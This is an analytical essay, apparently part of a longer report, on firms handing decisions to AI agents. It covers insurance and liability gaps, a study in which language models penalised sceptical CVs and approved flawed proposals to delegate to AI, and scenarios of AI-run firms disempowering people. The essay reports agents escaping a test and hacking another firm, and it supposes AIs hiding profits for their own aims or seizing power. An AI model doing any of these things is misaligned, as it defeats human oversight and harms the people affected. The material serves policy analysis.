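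The gap may be widest for agents that attack other firms. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that the victim's cyber insurance may well cover such an attack, but the policy of the company that ran the agent will not automatically cover it. In that case the victim's insurer pays first, and unless it recovers the money, its other customers share the cost through higher premiums.

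New policies may fill part of the gap. The insurer Cowbell plans to start selling small and medium-sized US businesses cover in January 2027 for agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The cover could encourage caution if Cowbell charges less for agents with strict limits. If every customer pays the same, it could reduce caution, because a firm would no longer bear the cost of giving its agent too much freedom.

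Regulation is slow. Saeri and colleagues note that the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. They also cite evidence that less demanding rules can work. After the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms. A reporting rule might have less effect on an AI firm's risks, because they are harder to measure than its emissions.

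The $50 million in the payments example already includes damage to the firm's reputation. Without a change in the law, the firm's own loss would have to exceed $200 million to stop the deployment. That could happen at a bank whose customers can easily leave. It is much less likely when the victims are strangers who never learn which company's agent harmed them. A startup that sells AI agents may even welcome the publicity from the agents' mistakes.

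### Advisers that prefer less caution

In the example so far, the payments company knows that the chance of failure is 5%. In practice, someone has to estimate it, and firms increasingly use AI to prepare such decisions and to screen the people who make them. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI in these ways leads to more delegation to AI.

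A model rewrote the opening paragraph of each of 566 real CVs in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one was neutral about it, one did not mention it, and one was sceptical, stressing verification and human oversight in a professional tone. Seven models then chose between versions of the same CV. On a scale from −100 (always choosing the sceptical version) to 100 (always choosing the trusting one), GPT-4o scored 81, and the lowest score was 42.

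Every model also ranked the sceptical version below both the neutral version and the version without AI, but the models differed on whether the trusting version ranked above the neutral one. They seem to have penalised caution more than they rewarded enthusiasm.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o played the members of company boards, and all the members of a board shared the same attitude to AI. The boards voted on 154 business proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations or sums that didn't add up.

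| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% |
| AI not mentioned | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The trusting board approved flawed proposals to give AI executive authority 28 percentage points more often than other flawed proposals. For the neutral board the difference was 36 points.

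The trusting board's votes are weak evidence because the researchers had told GPT-4o to trust AI. The neutral board's votes are stronger evidence because it favoured delegation without that instruction. But all its members were the same 2024 model, and Mao and colleagues do not claim that real directors would vote the same way. In hiring, real differences in qualifications also limited the effect of an applicant's attitude.

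If the bias carries over to real firms, some will deploy agents that are bad even for the firms' owners. A board that misses a fatal flaw might put the chance of failure at 5% when it is 25%, and approve a deployment on which the company should expect to lose $2.5 million. Making the company liable for more of the harm would not correct that estimate, though it would give the directors a stronger reason to check it. In this test, the sceptical board approved as many sound proposals as the trusting one. Mao and colleagues did not test mixed boards, so their test does not show whether one sceptical director is enough.

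## What could follow if most firms hand decisions to AI

The payments company's agent could do $450 million of harm, but people would still run most other firms and could learn from the failure. Some researchers worry that if AI ran most firms, people could lose control over what the economy produces and for whom, even though each firm might have a good reason to delegate.

Companies run by AI could cause harm in two ways. Suppose a company that bottles water puts an AI in charge and tells it to maximise profit. The AI might pump the local wells dry because this is legal and profitable, in which case the harm comes from the goal its owners gave it. Or the AI might have picked up an aim of its own in training, such as acquiring more computers, and hide part of the profit to pay for them. Better tests might reveal the hidden spending, but they would not help the neighbours whose wells run dry,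 because in that case the AI is working as its owners intended.

### Owners who release an AI on purpose

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that the owners of a powerful AI might release it themselves, or even put it in charge of a large corporation. They might do so for profit, under competitive pressure, to commit a crime, because they think the AI deserves freedom, because they trust it, or out of desperation. Writers on AI risk have often imagined instead developers trying to confine an AI that tries to escape.

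For firms, the argument has four premises. AI becomes better than people at running a company. Some owners therefore let it act alone. Their rivals have to do the same or lose customers. By the time the danger is clear, so much depends on the AI that taking its power back would do too much damage. The first three premises describe ordinary competition. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, because a company that can still go back to human managers and keep operating has not lost control.

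Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, expects startups to hand decisions to AI first, because established companies have more to lose from a malfunction. Andon Labs and Skyfall, both startups, fit this expectation. Sotala also cites Knight Capital as evidence that firms will trust software with enormous sums despite the possible losses. But Knight's staff could still shut their program down after 45 minutes, so the case is evidence that firms use software recklessly, not that they come to depend on it.

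An AI can also gain control while people formally approve everything. Sotala imagines an AI corporate adviser whose advice has never been wrong. A manager who thinks its latest recommendation is probably a mistake will probably follow it anyway, because managers may lose their job if they overrule a recommendation that was right, while everybody blames the AI if they follow one that fails.

### The Omega Team

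In *The Last Invention of Man*, a Nautilus excerpt from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), a small group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. The team first has it do small online tasks such as transcribing recordings. Each dollar spent on computing brings in more than $2, and the money doubles every eight hours until the team is earning about $1 million a day. The team then opens an entertainment company with AI-made films, which takes in over $100 million a day within three months.

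Prometheus also invents batteries, solar panels and robots, which the Omegas sell through seemingly unrelated companies that they secretly control. The Omegas spend the profits on free news channels and community projects, win over voters in one country after another, and end up running a world government.

Prometheus never escapes in the excerpt. The Omegas keep it off the internet and run the software it writes for outside use inside a sealed, simulated computer. They avoid the computer games market because a game needs full access to the customer's machine. The AI serves its owners faithfully, and the danger is that a few unelected people come to govern everyone else. Impett notes in *Prometheus Wired* that Tegmark also thinks Prometheus would eventually escape the Omegas' control.

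The story assumes that one group has a far better AI than anyone else, can turn this lead into money and the money into political power, and can hide which companies it owns. Hiding ownership is realistic because the US Treasury no longer requires companies formed in the United States to report their owners. The most important assumption is the large, secret lead. If others had a similar AI, they would compete for the same online tasks and profits would shrink, as they do when trading firms use the same forecast.

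The Omegas also make money far faster than AI agents have so far. At their rate, $1,000 becomes $1 million in ten doublings, or 80 hours. Andon Labs' agents had 77 hours and $1,000 per business, and all 15 businesses lost money.

### Companies that trade mainly with one another

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a "production web" with no secret group behind it:

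1. Companies buy software that recommends management decisions, then let it manage the staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotics trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from firms outside the web.
3. They sell people very cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The low prices also make it hard to bring a competition case, because US courts look mainly for harm to consumers.
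4. People decide to stop the companies but can't, because they depend on them for basic needs and the factories are well defended.
5. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch also tells other versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever company takes the next step toward automation. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them. Persuading a single company not to automate would therefore achieve little, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a careful team loses to a careless one.

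The hardest step to explain is why the companies would keep producing once their owners no longer benefit. Shareholders need drinking water too, and an AI that served them faithfully would protect it if they asked. In Critch's story, the software's real goals come from its training and only roughly match what the owners wanted. The companies could also keep producing under obedient AI if their boards stopped giving it instructions. If consulting the board takes a week and a rival doesn't wait, each board may tell its AI to ask less often, even though they would all prefer that everyone slowed down.

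A firm that serves its owners may suffer less from competition than the story requires. Suppose two companies earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a fifth of its profit to its owners and grows by 8%. After 30 years the first is about 17 times its original size and the second about ten times, but the second has survived and paid its owners every year. The smaller company is in danger only if the larger one can use its size to take away customers or raw materials. A review posted below Critch's essay adds that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against automated ones.

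### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that requires neither a secret lead nor a sudden jump in ability. It runs roughly as follows:

- Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well.
- They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work.
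- AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that need.
- Problems in one area then spread to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing the law.

In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them content. If it depended on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have more reason to please those companies.

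Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but have less influence. For example, if people's income doubles from $80 to $160 while the economy's output grows from $100 to $1,000, their share falls from 80% to 16%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. If AI-run companies spent the other $840 bidding up the price of land and electricity, that $160 might buy less than $80 did before.

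All of this depends on the claim that institutions would stop serving people they don't need. Pensions are some evidence against it, because governments pay them to people who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison, since their governments can raise a lot of money with few workers. Norway invests its oil income for its citizens and is still a democracy, while Saudi Arabia holds no national elections. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the rights people have before machines replace them matter a great deal.

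An AI with its own aims would make this worse, but Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each system obey its developers would not be enough to prevent it. Obedient AI managers at a thousand companies could each replace the staff on the owners' orders.

### Can people take the decisions back?

Owners can dismiss an AI manager more easily than a human one. Andon Labs could switch Luna off at any time, a lender can refuse to renew a loan, and a court can order the sale of a company. American corporations must also have human directors. These are strong safeguards while only some firms rely on AI, because some people still know how to do the work.

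They may weaken later. The replacement for a bad AI manager will often be another AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can replace them. Suppose a wholesaler has replaced all its buyers with an AI that now wastes $1 million a year. If hiring and training new buyers would cost $8 million, and employing them would then cost as much as running the AI, switching back would take eight years to pay for itself, so the owners may keep the AI even though they still have the power to dismiss it.

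Competing AI systems could also check one another. One company's AI might expose a rival's false invoices, and the Vending-Bench agents often undercut the cartels they had joined. But competition also pushes owners to remove human approval, and systems built on the same model can share its blind spots, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did. Sotala adds that the presence of several AI systems with their own aims could make each of them act sooner. If a system has a 10% chance of seizing power today and expects this to fall to 5% as its rivals improve, it has a reason to try today.

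Governments have more power than any of these. They can tax AI companies and share the money, require human approval for certain decisions, or cut off a data centre's electricity. But in one of Critch's versions, countries with loose rules attract automated companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Taxes have the same problem if the companies can easily move.

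Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. When people expect to lose their jobs or their influence, they organise, strike and vote for new laws, often before the change arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Fear of AI could likewise change the course of AI well before it can run most firms.

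The objection makes it less likely that people would gradually lose power without a fight, though the conflict could itself do great damage. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI can also weaken the resistance, since a strike has little force against a company that needs no workers and AI may shape what people read and believe. People therefore have most leverage while firms still need their labour. Recent lawmaking has been mixed, with New York restricting rent-setting software and the European Union postponing its rules for high-risk AI.

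### Customers, prices and machines that copy themselves

A further objection is that companies need customers, and customers are human. A bakery run by AI still has to bake bread that people like. This is a good argument as long as people have money and do their own shopping. If wages fell, people would need income from shares or from the state to remain customers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on economists' simulations in which wages rise and then collapse before AI can do every job, so a few years of rising wages would not show that wages will stay high.

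People may also let AI agents shop for them. Hadfield and Koh expect the agents to compare prices better than people do, which could make goods cheaper. The agents will sometimes misjudge what their users want. Random mistakes largely cancel out across a big market, but if most agents favour the same online marketplace, or a seller learns to manipulate them, prices stop reflecting what people want and companies produce the wrong things.

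Hadfield and Koh also describe a more extreme result from a 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and buyers can't reliably tell them from normal machines. The mutants take over, all activity goes into making more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

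A small difference can have this effect. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is a mutant, and each year a normal machine is replaced by one copy and a mutant by 1.1 copies. The mutants outnumber the normal machines after 73 years. An inspector who found and scrapped 10% of the mutants each year would stop their growth, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1. Ely and Szentes show that prices alone can't stop this growth. Their result undermines the assumption that a market will always end up serving its human customers, though it is not a forecast.

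### What experts expect by 2030

The expert judgements that Saeri and colleagues compared with companies' documents come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. The specialists rated 24 risks in three rounds, and after each round they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. The table shows the average chance they gave that two of these risks would cause a catastrophe by the end of 2030.

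| Risk | If nothing changes | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power and wealth concentrate among those who control AI | 18.0% | 11% |
| A race leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts thought precautions would do less about concentrated power than about the race. One reasoned that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to profit from it, which makes their position hard to reverse by technical means. Their advantage resembles the Omega Team's, except that the Omega Team worked in secret.

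The survey did not ask about firms that delegate their decisions, and it counted a loss of just over $100 billion, about 0.3% of annual US output, as a catastrophe, so its percentages do not estimate the chance that people lose control of the economy. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. On the other hand, a five-year horizon leaves out most of the slow change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

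### What to watch for

The four accounts predict different things, so evidence could support one and count against another.

| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala: owners can't take power back | Firms keep an AI after serious failures because they can't operate without it | Firms return decisions to people after failures and stay in business |
| Tegmark: a hidden owner | One group earns unusual profits in many unrelated industries with an AI that nobody else has | Rivals match each advance within months, and the profits disappear |
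| Critch: a production web | AI-run firms sell more and more to one another, while their dividends and sales to people stagnate | Most of what they produce still reaches consumers, directly or through other firms |
| Kulveit and colleagues: institutions stop needing people | Labour's share of income falls far below 60%, and public services and political rights then shrink | Labour's share falls, but people keep their incomes and rights through taxes, shares and votes |

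Current figures are little help in judging any of these four accounts. The Census Bureau counts firms that use AI, and most of them use it only to help people with their tasks. A more useful figure would be the share of large decisions, say those worth over $1 million, that take effect without human approval. If that share rose quickly in many industries, all four would become more plausible.

This figure would need a second one, because approval can become a formality. Suppose one company lets its AI make 40% of large decisions alone, and people review the rest and reject one in ten. Another company requires approval for every decision, but its reviewers have accepted 999 of the last 1,000 proposals, including 19 of the 20 that auditors had deliberately spoiled. The AI has more control at the second company, even though that company would report no decisions made without approval.
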